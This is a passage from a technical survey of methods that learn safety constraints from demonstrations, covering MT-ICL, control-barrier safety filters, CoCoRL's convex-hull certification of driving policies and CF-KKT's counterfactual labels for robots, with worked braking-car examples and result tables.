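The lemma makes the tube a possible answer, but whether a learner returns it depends on the algorithm. Qadri and colleagues analyse an existing one called MT-ICL, for multi-task inverse constraint learning, which alternates between two programs. The first, which they call the learner, looks for the policy with the highest reward under the current constraint. The second is a classifier that looks for a constraint function c on which the learner's trips score high and the demonstrator's score low. If J(π, f) is the expected total of f over trips driven by policy π, and δ is a small allowance, the two problems are:

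learner: choose π to maximise J(π, r), subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ;

classifier: choose c to maximise J(learner, c) − J(demonstrator, c).

The full version averages the classifier's objective over the tasks and over the policies from earlier rounds. In the first round the constraint is empty, so the learner drives at full speed through the spot where the tree stands. The classifier compares these trips with the demonstrator's and gives high values to states where the car is moving fast near the tree. The learner then retrains with those states forbidden, and the cycle repeats.

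Let ρ_L(s) and ρ_D(s) be the frequencies with which the learner and the demonstrator visit state s. For the theoretical result, the classifier may take any value at any state, and it trains with a logistic loss on pairs of states, one from each source. Its best answer, up to a constant, is

c(s) = log( ρ_L(s) / ρ_D(s) ).

The paper counts a state as forbidden only if this value is infinite. A state the demonstrator visits has a positive denominator, so it is permitted even if the learner visits it too. A state that only the learner visits has a denominator of zero, so it is forbidden. For a state that neither visits, the ratio is zero divided by zero, and the data put no condition on c(s). In practice, its label depends on the neural network's architecture, its starting weights and what it learned about other states.

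This ratio is a version of the concentrability ratio from offline reinforcement learning, with the learner as the candidate policy. Offline theorists take an infinite ratio to mean that the data cannot support a judgement. Using the classifier as a constraint instead assumes that an infinite ratio proves a state is forbidden, which is justified only if the demonstrator would have visited every allowed state.

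Practical versions replace infinity with a cutoff. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) trains a classifier with squared-error loss to output 1 on the learner's states and −1 on the demonstrator's. If a state occurs n_L times in the learner's sample and n_D times in the demonstrator's, the output that minimizes the loss is (n_L − n_D)/(n_L + n_D). With a cutoff of 0.6, which the paper uses in two of its four tasks, the state is forbidden when the learner's count is at least four times the demonstrator's. Some states that the demonstrator visited can therefore be forbidden.

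### The positivity assumption in the proof

By Theorem 4.2, one round of this procedure recovers the tube exactly if both programs are perfect and both policies maximise reward plus entropy. The entropy term favours policies that spread their probability over many actions, so such a policy gives some probability to every action the constraint allows, as the exp(β r) model did for the bread driver.

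The proof then compares the states the two policies visit. The learner has no constraint in the first round, so its random actions take it everywhere, including into the tube. By Lemma 4.1, the demonstrator never enters the tube, but its random actions take it everywhere else. The ratio ρ_L/ρ_D is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite outside it, so the forbidden states are exactly those in the tube.

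The requirement that the demonstrator visit every state outside the tube is a positivity assumption. It is stronger than the assumption in the survey by Liu and colleagues, which concerns the permitted actions in each state, because the demonstrator must also be able to reach every permitted state from the starting points. A fenced courtyard may be safe to drive in, but if the only way in is through the fence, only the unconstrained learner gets there, and the classifier labels the whole courtyard as forbidden.

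A demonstrator may also avoid safe states out of habit. Suppose the driver of the car with strong brakes always slows at 3 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 66.7 metres, so the log contains no states at that speed and a shorter distance. The learner does reach such states, and the classifier forbids them. The learned constraint is therefore the tube of a car that can brake at no more than 3 m/s², although this car can stop from 20 m/s in 25 metres. We can't tell from the learned boundary whether the driver was cautious or the brakes were weak.

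Using many tasks makes the assumption easier to meet, because drivers with different starting points and destinations visit more states, even if none of them acts at random. Small samples are still a problem, because a state that each trip has a 0.1 per cent chance of visiting will be missing from 150 trips with probability 0.86. The learner can run its simulator for as long as necessary, so it will probably visit many such states. With few demonstrations, the learned set of forbidden states therefore tends to be too large, because it includes harmless states that only the learner has visited. In states that neither policy has visited, the constraint can wrongly forbid a safe state or wrongly allow a dangerous one.

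Researchers who can collect whatever data they want avoid this problem by design. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the states from which a simulated car can stay safe. Its fixed data set has starting states sampled uniformly from the state space, plus extra ones near the obstacle. The steering actions are random or at their limits, and the data set labels every step that ends inside the obstacle. The car moves at a constant speed of 1 and turns at a rate of at most 1, so its tightest circle has a radius of 1. The obstacle is a disc with a radius of 0.8. A car that points straight at the disc's centre can't avoid hitting the disc if it is less than about 1.5 from the centre, or about 0.7 from the edge. The uniform sample includes such states, which no safe demonstration could contain.

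### Two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested how much of the theorem still holds when neither program is perfect. Their simulated vehicle has a position, a heading, and a nominal forward speed of 0.6, and a disturbance of up to 0.6 acts on it along each axis. It must get from a start to a goal without hitting a circular obstacle of radius 1. The controls change the forward speed and turn the vehicle. Each control ranges from −1.5 to 1.5 in an agile version and from −0.7 to 0.7 in a non-agile version.

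These ranges determine how well each car can avoid a crash. Facing the obstacle, the agile car can back away at 0.9, which exceeds the strongest diagonal push of about 0.85. The non-agile car can back away at only 0.1, so it has to turn aside early enough. On a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states, a solver computed a tube not much larger than the obstacle for the agile car and a clearly larger one for the non-agile car.

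For each car, the researchers trained a demonstrator that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 150 trips with different starts and goals, and ran MT-ICL on them. The constraint was a small neural network with outputs between −1 and 1, and they treated states with outputs above 0.6 as forbidden. The two learned sets resembled the two computed tubes, and the set was larger for the non-agile car, as the theorem predicts. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to states that the demonstrations covered poorly. They had limited the number of tasks because the learner has to train a complete policy for each one.

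The paper also reports classification scores, but according to the chart's caption they compare the learned set with the obstacle, not with the tube. If the caption is right, learning the non-agile car's tube perfectly would lower some of these scores, because every state outside the obstacle where a crash is unavoidable would count as a false alarm. So the evidence that the network learned the tube comes mainly from comparing pictures.

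The experiment also shows why the difference between a tube and an obstacle is easy to overlook. The two nearly coincide for a vehicle agile enough to always get away. Qadri and colleagues note that research on inverse constraint learning often uses agile systems, which has given the impression that the methods recover the true constraint.

### Moving the constraint to another vehicle

A learned tube depends on the demonstrator's vehicle as well as the obstacle, so it may be wrong for a different vehicle. Suppose the monitor in the car with weak brakes uses the constraint learned from the car with strong brakes. At 20 m/s, it allows the car to get as close as 25 metres to the tree. If the driver brakes fully at that point, the car still hits the tree at 14 m/s, or about 51 km/h. If the constraints are swapped the other way, the car with strong brakes must needlessly slow to 14 m/s by 25 metres,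 where it could safely be doing 20. Qadri and colleagues likewise conclude that their agile car's constraint is too small for their non-agile car, which will probably crash while it trains, and that the non-agile car's constraint makes the agile car take needless detours.

Chou and colleagues, by contrast, describe their grid method as generalising across dynamics. Any state that the method proves forbidden lies in every candidate set, including the true one, so it is off limits to any vehicle. The classifier returns a single candidate set, which under ideal conditions contains every state from which a crash is unavoidable. That set covers far more than the thin shell that Chou and colleagues can prove forbidden, but it applies to only one vehicle.

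*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows when a learned hard constraint is guaranteed to work in a new setting. It will prevent a forbidden action there if that action would earn more reward than the demonstrator's own in both the old setting and the new one. For the two braking cars at 20 m/s, this guarantee covers the last 25 metres but not the stretch between 25 and 50 metres, where the car with weak brakes needs protection.

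They also bound the reward that a policy loses by using a transferred constraint. The bound grows with the error in the learned constraint and with the difference between the two sets of dynamics, which they measure as an angle. It holds only if the true constraint is the same in both settings and if positivity holds, meaning that every permitted state is visited with at least some fixed, positive frequency.

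In their tests on four small grids, the new settings raised the chance of a random move from 5 to 10 per cent and the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. The learned constraints kept the agent safe, while penalties included in the reward did not. But an agent on a grid has no momentum, so the states from which it cannot avoid a forbidden cell are nearly the same as the forbidden cells themselves. The tests did not include the kind of change that distinguishes the two cars.

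Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from several vehicles and keeping only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. For the two braking cars, this leaves the 25-metre tube of the car that brakes better, which is still much larger than the tree. The intersection shrinks to the tree itself only if some vehicle in the collection can stop almost at once.

They also suggest learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the vehicle's dynamics. If the classifier's input includes distance but not speed, and some drivers have parked right beside the tree, then the demonstrations cover every distance above zero and the learned constraint forbids only contact. This is the true constraint, and it holds for every car. But a monitor that used it directly would flag a violation only at impact, so each new vehicle would still need its own tube, computed from the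 constraint and that vehicle's dynamics.

### Labels for a safety filter

For a machine that stays with the vehicle it learned from, the tube is more useful than the obstacle. Yang and Sibai use it to train a safety filter, a monitor with a fallback that overrides dangerous actions. The filter relies on a control barrier function B, which is positive in states where the system can remain safe and negative elsewhere. In its simplest form, the filter allows only those controls for which

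dB/dt + αB ≥ 0, with α > 0,

and among these it picks the one closest to the control that the ordinary controller proposes. The condition lets B fall quickly while it is large but stops it from falling below zero.

For the car with strong brakes, B can be the value V = d − v²/16. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the condition requires no braking at 45 metres from the tree, 4 m/s² at 35 metres, and the full 8 m/s² at 25 metres. If B were the distance to the tree, the condition would first fail at 20 metres, when the car is already five metres too close to stop. A filter therefore needs information about which states make a crash unavoidable, and labels that mark only the obstacle do not contain it.

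Yang and Sibai start with demonstrations, the system's dynamics, and a reference controller that performs the task without regard to safety. They learn a constraint with a variant of MT-ICL, use it to label new trajectories from the reference controller, and train a neural network on those labels to serve as B. For comparison, they train the same kind of network with labels from a known barrier function. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision and the percentage that reached the goal.

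| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, learned labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Car with limited steering | 1.8 | 0.3 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 | 1.5 | 77.2 | 98.0 |

The learned labels are nearly as good as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the quadrotor, a flying robot that must not hit the ground. The quadrotor has six state variables and only 60 demonstrations, compared with two variables and 150 demonstrations for the point robot, so thin coverage may explain part of the difference. A shortcut that postpones training B until the last round explains another part, since collisions fell to 9.3 per cent without it. Two earlier methods, which do not use the reference controller to find out what the demonstrator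 avoided, led to collisions in about 66 and 75 per cent of the quadrotor runs.

The point robot can stop anywhere, so its tube is the obstacle itself. The learned constraint marked the obstacle correctly, but it also forbade open ground farther away, because the demonstrations were concentrated around the obstacle. Yang and Sibai expected this. Their method needs demonstrations that cover the safe states well, because it treats any safe state that the filtered controller visits but the demonstrator does not as forbidden.

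The results also depend heavily on the cutoff between permitted and forbidden, which Yang and Sibai set at 0.6 for the point robot and the quadrotor, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum. They recommend trying a range of values on validation data. A designer who compares those values by their collision rates must already know what counts as a collision, which in many applications is what the designer hoped to learn from the demonstrations.

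## Highway driving policies certified by mixing demonstrated behaviour

Yang and Sibai's filter depends on a cutoff on a network's output to classify each state as safe or unsafe. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which avoids the cutoff because it evaluates whole policies instead of states. CoCoRL accepts a new policy if the policy's average behaviour is a mixture of the average behaviours of policies known to be safe.

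Unlike most of the methods above, CoCoRL does not infer constraints from detours. Its demonstrators can therefore have different, unknown rewards and pursue them badly, as long as they all obey the same constraints.

### Average features and the proof

Lindner and colleagues describe each moment of driving by a list of numbers called features. One feature might be 1 when the car exceeds the speed limit and 0 otherwise. The feature expectation of a policy π is the sum of these lists over a trip, averaged over all the trips the policy might produce:

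f(π) = E[ Σ γ^t f(s_t, a_t) ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. If we ignore this discount and divide by the length of the trip, the result for the speeding feature is the share of time the policy spends speeding. A driver who speeds 20 per cent of the time and tailgates 5 per cent of the time is then the point (0.20, 0.05), and a driver with the opposite habits is (0.05, 0.20).

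The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest set that contains them and every straight line between any two of its members. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. CoCoRL accepts π if f(π) lies in the hull of the k demonstrated policies, which means that there are weights λ1 to λk, none negative and adding up to 1, such that

f(π) = λ1 f(π1) + … + λk f(πk).

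The proof that π is safe takes two steps. Suppose the cost of each step is a weighted sum of its features, with weights φ that the learner does not know. The expected total cost J(π) is then the same weighted sum of the feature expectations, φ · f(π). For an accepted policy,

J(π) = λ1 J(π1) + … + λk J(πk) ≤ λ1 α + … + λk α = α,

because each demonstrator stays within the budget α. The learner needs to know neither φ nor α, and the argument works for any number of constraints at once.

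With the two drivers above, CoCoRL accepts a policy at (0.125, 0.125) but rejects one at (0.02, 0.02), which hardly ever speeds or tailgates, because nothing in the data shows that less speeding is safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because for every policy outside the hull, there are possible constraints that all the demonstrators satisfy but that policy violates. The hull thus resembles the trivial solution of forbidding everything not in the log, but is less strict because it also allows mixtures of the demonstrated behaviour.

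If the demonstrators are perfectly optimal, the learner can also prove some policies unsafe. Suppose one driver speeds 5 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and each driver's reward depends only on speeding. A policy that speeds 30 per cent of the time must be forbidden, because the second driver would have preferred it, and so must a policy that never speeds, because the first driver would have preferred that. The second conclusion is absurd for real traffic, where the first driver may have been inattentive now and then.

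Safe demonstrations are enough to ensure safety, but they must also be varied to find a good policy. Lindner and colleagues show that with optimal demonstrators, CoCoRL eventually finds the best safe policy if the new reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. If the true safe set has 16 corners, 1,843 demonstrations are enough under their bound to keep the chance of losing any reward to at most 5 per cent. The bakery's new customer beyond Quarry Road would break the same-distribution condition, because no demonstrator had a reward like that.

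### Two routes around a tree

Suppose a tree stands in the middle of a track, and the demonstrators pass it on the left or on the right. Measured as a fraction of the track's width, the left route is at 0.2, the tree at 0.5 and the right route at 0.8. A policy that tosses a coin before each trip to choose which route to follow is safe, but one that averages the two routes drives at 0.5 and hits the tree every time.

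If position is the only feature, both policies average 0.5, which is halfway between the demonstrators, and CoCoRL accepts both. The proof does not apply here because it requires the cost to be a multiple of the position, and the actual cost is zero at 0.2, high at 0.5 and zero again at 0.8.

If we replace position with a feature that is 1 whenever the car touches the tree, both demonstrators score 0, so the hull is the single point 0. The coin-tossing policy passes and the policy that drives down the middle fails. But whoever chose this feature already knew that touching the tree matters, and the demonstrations only showed how much contact is acceptable.

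A designer who does not know which features matter can divide the track into cells and use one feature for each combination of cell and action. Every cost that depends only on the cell and the action is a weighted sum of these features, so the premise always holds when the number of states is finite. However, an accepted policy's visits must then match a mixture of the demonstrators' visits, so the policy can never enter a cell that no demonstrator entered.

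CoCoRL can therefore accept a policy that enters new states only if the features are coarser than the states, so that a new state can have the same features as a visited one. The designer must then assume that states with the same features have the same cost, as with the robot that judged every hill by its slope. In the first version of their paper (2023), Lindner and colleagues list the need for suitable features as a limitation of the method, and they expect that learning features that capture safety will become more important as applications grow more complex.

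### What an average leaves out

Even with the right features, CoCoRL's guarantee covers only the expected total cost. Suppose a demonstrator exceeds the speed limit for a tenth of every trip. CoCoRL also accepts a policy that obeys the limit on nine trips out of ten and speeds throughout the other one, because the average is the same. Unless one of the features records schools, it also accepts a policy that speeds just as much but only past a school, where no demonstrator ever sped.

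This difference disappears for a hard constraint, because a budget of zero rules out even rare violations. With a positive budget, a policy can seriously violate the constraint on a single trip as long as such trips are rare. For example, a policy that crashes once in a hundred trips satisfies a limit of 0.01 expected crashes per trip.

The certificate also applies to a policy as a whole, so a safety monitor cannot use it to judge whether the next turn is safe. If a safety filter overrides some of the policy's actions, the combination is a new policy with different averages, and somebody has to check it again.

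In practice, the learner has to estimate each demonstrator's averages from recorded trips. Suppose there are 200 drivers and four constraints, and the designer wants to be 95 per cent sure that estimation errors won't lead to accepting a policy that exceeds a limit by more than one percentage point. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard worst-case bound for averages, the designer needs about 48,000 trips per driver, or about 1,900 if the margin is five percentage points. Lindner and colleagues prove a bound of this type and also describe a more conservative hull, which contains only the points that lie inside the original hull for every plausible value of the averages. This smaller hull can be empty when each driver has supplied only a few trips.

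### Grids and an intersection

The first experiments used ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal cells, 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them, and four constraints. Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, which explains behaviour by inferring a reward. These methods represented the constraints as a penalty. One inferred a reward for each demonstrator and averaged them. Another inferred individual rewards and a shared penalty, and the third was given the true rewards and inferred only the penalty. A fourth baseline stored perfect copies of the demonstrators' policies and used whichever scored best on the new reward.

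The researchers tested each method on the original task, with new goals, and on a grid with different dynamics, with 100 random seeds per setting. CoCoRL's policies were safe in all three settings, while none of the three penalty methods was reliably safe in any. The stored policies did exactly as well as CoCoRL in the first two settings but violated the constraints when the dynamics changed.

The tie occurs because the rewards on these grids are weighted sums of the features, and a weighted sum over a hull is always highest at a corner. Every corner is a demonstrated policy, so CoCoRL could do no better than repeat one of them.

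When the dynamics change, a stored policy no longer produces the visits that made it safe. CoCoRL instead looks for a policy whose visits under the new dynamics lie in the old hull. The proof still covers such a policy because it does not depend on the dynamics. This is an advantage over the learned tubes, which fit only one vehicle. But someone has to measure the candidate policy's averages in the new setting. For a car with weak brakes, this includes measuring how often it crashes, preferably in a simulator. In the grid experiments, one move in five was random during training and none was random in the test. This change was fairly easy to handle, because an agent in the test grid can reproduce any pattern of cell visits from the training grid by choosing a random move a fifth of the time.

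A small example from the paper shows why a shared penalty can fail. In a single state with two actions, the constraints allow each action at most half the time, so the only permitted policy is to toss a fair coin. One demonstrator earns 1 for either action. Another earns 0 for the first action and 1 for the second. To make the coin toss optimal for the second demonstrator, a penalty has to take 1 more from the second action than from the first, but this makes the first action strictly better for the first demonstrator, so no single penalty works for both. Even with one demonstrator, a penalty that makes the actions equally good also makes it optimal to choose the same action every time, which the constraints forbid.

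The driving experiments used highway-env, a simple two-dimensional simulator, and took place at a four-way intersection rather than on a highway. The demonstrators were programs with different destinations and preferences for speed and heading. A policy counted as safe if it spent no more than 20 per cent of its steps above the speed limit, 20 per cent too close to another car, 10 per cent off the road and 5 per cent in a collision.

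In one transfer test, all the demonstrators turned left or right, and the new task was to go straight. In another, the surrounding drivers were defensive during the demonstrations and aggressive afterwards. The results below are averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | Original setting | New task: going straight | Aggressive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoRL | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Often unsafe | Violations much more frequent | Often unsafe |
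| Stored demonstrator policies | Safe, with higher reward than CoCoRL | Low reward | Unsafe |

CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high rewards. The policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, since crashing also reduced their reward, but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

Sometimes the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, so the program fell back on a controller that stands still before the intersection and earns no reward. The researchers supplied this controller because they knew it was safe, but they could not necessarily have inferred this from the hull. If standing still scores zero on all four violation features, the hull contains it only if some demonstrator also scored zero on all four.

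CoCoRL's success at going straight depended on which features it was given. The simulator records nine, including one that is 1 when the car reaches the goal straight ahead, but the researchers gave CoCoRL only the four that record violations. With all nine, the "straight ahead" feature would have been zero for every demonstrator and therefore throughout the hull, so CoCoRL would have rejected every policy that reached the goal. Lindner and colleagues say that the method also works with all nine features if the demonstrations are more numerous and more diverse, but for this task some of them would have to go straight. The researchers were right to assume that going straight is not dangerous in itself, but CoCoRL could not have learned this from demonstrations of left and right turns.

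### The hull as a warning about extrapolation

Political scientists use the same shape to find questions that they cannot answer from their data. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, consider what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996. A regression model produces an estimate for this case as easily as for any other. In their simplest example, a model in which each year of education adds $1,000 to annual income also implies that fifty more years would add $50,000.

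King and Zeng treat each observation as a point whose coordinates are the explanatory variables. A question outside the convex hull of these points requires extrapolation, so its answer may depend more on the model than on the data. Their program checks for this by looking for weights that express the question as a mixture of observations. This takes seconds because the program doesn't compute the hull.

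They applied the test to 5,814 records, each describing one country in one year, and asked what would have happened if every autocracy had been a full democracy and every full democracy an autocracy. Only 28.4 per cent of these hypothetical cases fell inside the hull. The share was 53.1 per cent for democracies turned into autocracies and 17.6 per cent for autocracies turned into democracies. Canada as an autocracy in 1996 fell outside the hull, while Poland as an autocracy in 1990, just after it had become a democracy, fell inside.

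The paper also proves that models can disagree more when the question is farther from the data. Suppose two models g1 and g2 give about the same answer at a central point X* of the data, and their answers change by at most L1 and L2 per unit of distance. These limits are called Lipschitz constants. At any other point x,

|g1(x) − g2(x)| ≤ (L1 + L2) × (distance from x to X*), approximately.

If two models' estimates of crash risk can each change by at most three percentage points per metre, they can differ by up to 30 points five metres from where they agree. Both models could still make the same mistake, so this bound on their disagreement does not limit their error.

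In CoCoRL, each point is an average over a whole policy, and because costs are assumed to be linear, any policy whose point lies inside the hull is provably safe. King and Zeng's points are single observations, and they do not assume that outcomes are linear. The answer to a question inside their hull usually depends less on the model, but they acknowledge an exception when most of the data lie near the edge and the question falls in a sparse region in the middle.

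The tree stands in such a void. Its position, 0.5, lies between the demonstrated positions 0.2 and 0.8, but no demonstrator drove near it. For such cases King and Zeng add a second check based on Gower distance, which divides the difference in each variable by that variable's range in the data and averages the results. The tree is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 from the nearest demonstrated position. King and Zeng suggest that where voids are a serious risk, analysts could exclude questions without enough data within a distance of about 0.1, which would exclude the middle of the track.

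### Why new points fall outside

With many features, the hull has the opposite problem and excludes points that the data-generating process often produces. Suppose CoCoRL has 200 demonstrators, and another safe driver comes from the same population. The new driver can lie inside the hull only if they don't have the highest or lowest value of any feature among the 201 drivers. For one feature, the probability of this is 199/201. If the features vary independently, the probability is 96 per cent for four features, 37 per cent for 100 and 0.7 per cent for 500, which is the number of cell-action pairs on a ten-by-ten grid with five actions.

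These figures are upper limits, because a point can have an ordinary value on every feature and still combine those values in an unusual way. When there are more features than data points, the hull is flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a new point will almost never lie in it. Each feature added to CoCoRL therefore protects against one more possible hazard but makes it harder for any new policy to qualify.

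Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) measured this effect on images in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They randomly selected 10, 20 or 30 internal features of a trained image-recognition network and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Image collection | Training images | Inside, 10 features | Inside, 20 features | Inside, 30 features |
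|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000,000 | 90% | 26% | 1% |

They also quote a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point will probably lie inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d data points, or about 11 trillion when d = 100.

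Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an image is inside the hull is a poor guide to a model's accuracy, since networks classify test images very well even though almost all of them are outside. This does not refute King and Zeng's warning about Canada. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so they lie within its support even when they are outside the hull, whereas the records contain no autocracy that resembles Canada. Positivity depends on the support, which the hull can misrepresent by including points outside it, such as the tree, or by excluding points within it, such as most new photographs.

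King and Zeng use the hull because the support is hard to estimate with more than a few variables. Two critics called their test too severe and proposed using the support of an assumed population instead. King and Zeng (2009) replied in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that such an assumption can make almost any question look answerable. For example, if the observed values are 0, 1 and 3, an analyst who assumes a Poisson distribution would count 200 as covered, because that distribution gives every whole number from zero upwards some probability. Assuming a normal distribution would cover every number, however far from the data.

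## Robot constraints learned from generated violations

A learner that has no examples of forbidden behaviour can generate some with a model, but King and Zeng's warning about extrapolation then applies to the model. The grid method generated its lower-cost paths from supplied dynamics, and MT-ICL let an unconstrained learner crash in a simulator. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, by Zhang, Chou and Chiu, introduces Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which needs neither. CF-KKT first learns from safe demonstrations how the robot moves. It then uses this model to generate behaviour that would earn more reward than the demonstrator's, and trains a neural network to classify that behaviour as forbidden. No robot has to break the constraint, but the accuracy of the labels depends on how well the model predicts the effects of actions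 the demonstrator didn't take.

### What a stopping point reveals about a limit

KKT stands for the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which the best solution of a constrained problem normally satisfies. Suppose a crane trolley runs along a rail and its reward at position x is −(x − 5)², so that without a constraint it would stop at 5 metres. The operator knows that the trolley may not pass some point θ, and stops it at 3 metres. With the constraint written as c(x) = x − θ ≤ 0, the conditions introduce a multiplier λ, which measures how strongly the constraint pushes back against the reward:

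- c(x) ≤ 0: the trolley obeys the constraint.
- λ ≥ 0: the constraint can push the trolley back but never forward.
- λ c(x) = 0: the constraint pushes only when the trolley is exactly at the limit.
- r′(x) = λ c′(x): the push balances the pull of the reward.

At 3 metres the reward is still rising by 4 per metre, and c′ is 1, so λ = 4. Since λ isn't zero, c(3) must be zero, so θ = 3 and this one stop is enough to find the limit. If the operator had stopped at 5 metres, where the slope of the reward is zero, λ would also be zero and any limit at 5 metres or beyond would fit.

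For a robot, the conditions apply to a whole trajectory and include further multipliers for the dynamics, the rule for how each action changes the state. The learner therefore needs a differentiable model of the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues fit a neural network to the demonstrated transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action.

A single demonstration can be enough if the learner knows the form of the constraint except for one number, as with the trolley. The method recovered the exact radius of a sphere that a simulated quadcopter had to stay outside. It found a radius of 0.22 instead of 0.20 for a swimming robot, and a limit of −2.98 for a running robot that was not allowed to retreat past −3. It did worse on a four-legged robot with the same rule, setting the limit at −2.05 and so banning almost a full unit of permitted ground. The paper links this error to demonstrations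 that satisfy the optimality conditions less well.

If the form of c is unknown, the conditions show only that c is zero where the trolley stops, at 3 metres, and rises there. A ban on a strip one centimetre wide would fit, and so would a ban on the rest of the rail. To rule out the strip, the learner has to compare rewards at positions farther along the rail. Stopping at 4 metres would have earned more than stopping at 3, so if the operator chose the best permitted position, 4 metres must be forbidden. CF-KKT makes the same kind of comparison with generated trajectories.

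### How the method makes its labels

CF-KKT adds random noise to the actions in 24-step stretches of the demonstrations. It then runs the original and altered actions through the learned dynamics from the same starting state and compares the rewards. A robot might do well over 24 steps by ending up in a position from which it will do badly later, so a second network adds an estimate of the reward still to come. Whenever the altered version scores higher, training raises the constraint network's average output over the states in that version, where a positive output means "forbidden".

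The method relies on the inference drawn from better paths in the grid example. Zhang and colleagues prove that a higher-scoring stretch must contain at least one violation if the demonstrator is globally optimal and the dynamics and the estimate of future reward are exact. In practice, the method departs from this proof in two ways. It raises the average over all 24 steps, although only one of them has to be forbidden. It also estimates future reward with a network that has seen only the demonstrator's states. The proof assigns a value of minus infinity to any state with no safe continuation, but a network trained on successful runs has no examples of such states. A car speeding towards a tree could therefore have a high score at step 24, and the method would label its approach as forbidden before it hit anything. That label would be wrong if the constraint should cover only the tree, but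 right if it should cover every state from which a crash is unavoidable.

A second part of the training objective applies the KKT conditions to the demonstrations, penalising the network for forbidding demonstrated states and for slopes that don't balance. Zhang and colleagues apply it to one transition at a time, because the version for whole trajectories produced infinite or undefined losses on two robots and ruined the reward on the others. They also add a term that pulls the constraint's value at every demonstrated state towards zero, the boundary between permitted and forbidden. This is another preference that doesn't come from the data, and it assumes the demonstrator usually works close to the limit.

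Neither the KKT conditions nor the generated violations work well alone. In a test on a four-legged robot with a speed limit, 77 per cent of the transitions in a separate data set were permitted. A network trained only with the KKT conditions accepted 99 per cent of the transitions, and one trained only on generated violations accepted none. A network trained with both accepted 68 per cent. The generated violations help the network rank states by danger, and the demonstrations help it set the cutoff.

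### Violations and rewards

The main competing method, ICSDICE, also searches for behaviour that earns more reward than the demonstrator's, but it searches recorded data. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) presents the method and calls these patterns of behaviour "superior distributions". If the demonstrator is optimal, any such pattern must break the constraint somewhere. ICSDICE doesn't explore during training, but it needs a fixed data set of other behaviour that may include violations.

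In the robot tests by Zhang and colleagues, this extra data set had 200,000 transitions per task, and between 23 and 74 per cent of them broke the constraint. Collecting it therefore meant letting each simulated robot break its constraint at least 45,000 times. CF-KKT learned its constraints only from safe transitions, about 50,000 per task. The table gives the average number of steps in violation per 1,000-step episode, over ten random seeds. SMODICE is an imitation method that Zhang and colleagues adapted to also mark states as forbidden.

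| Robot and constraint | ICSDICE | SMODICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, forward speed at most 0.5 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged, limited joint speeds | 82.3 | 124.2 | 15.3 |
| Hopping, limited foot angle | 110.6 | 82.9 | 17.6 |
| Running, no retreat past −3 | 83.0 | 313.1 | 54.3 |
| Walking, forward speed at most 1 | 170.1 | 37.6 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on every task. Its average reward was higher on the second and third tasks (2,449 against 2,265, and 454 against 420) but lower on the other three. SMODICE had the fewest violations on the walking task, but its reward was much lower. Results varied widely between seeds. For the hopping robot, the standard deviation of CF-KKT's violations was 21.2, more than their average.

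The phrase "without unsafe data" in the title applies only to learning the constraint. For every method, Zhang and colleagues trained the final policies partly on the extra data set, after using the learned constraint to filter out transitions. A team with only safe demonstrations could learn the constraint this way but would have to train its policy differently.

They also tested the methods on four simulated mazes. On a scale where 1 means that the learned and true forbidden regions coincide, CF-KKT averaged 0.71, ICSDICE 0.43 and SMODICE 0.38. To calculate this score, they treated the 15 per cent of the map that each method rated most suspicious as forbidden, so it measures the shape of the region and not the method's own cutoff. A planner that used CF-KKT's maps spent 4 to 9 per cent of its time in truly forbidden areas, compared with 14 to 21 per cent for ICSDICE. Even a planner with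 the true map spent up to 6 per cent of its time there, because its controller cut across corners.

### A dynamics model with missing actions

The weak point of CF-KKT is that the model which predicts the results of other actions learned only from the demonstrator's. Suppose a robot's position changes by exactly the action it takes, so the true dynamics are x′ = x + u. The reward for a step is −x′² − u², which favours positions near zero and small actions. With no constraint at all, the best single step is u = −x/2, and the demonstrator always takes it. Every recorded transition then halves the distance to zero, and at least three models fit the log without error:

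x′ = x + u,  x′ = 0.5x,  x′ = 0.25x − 0.5u.

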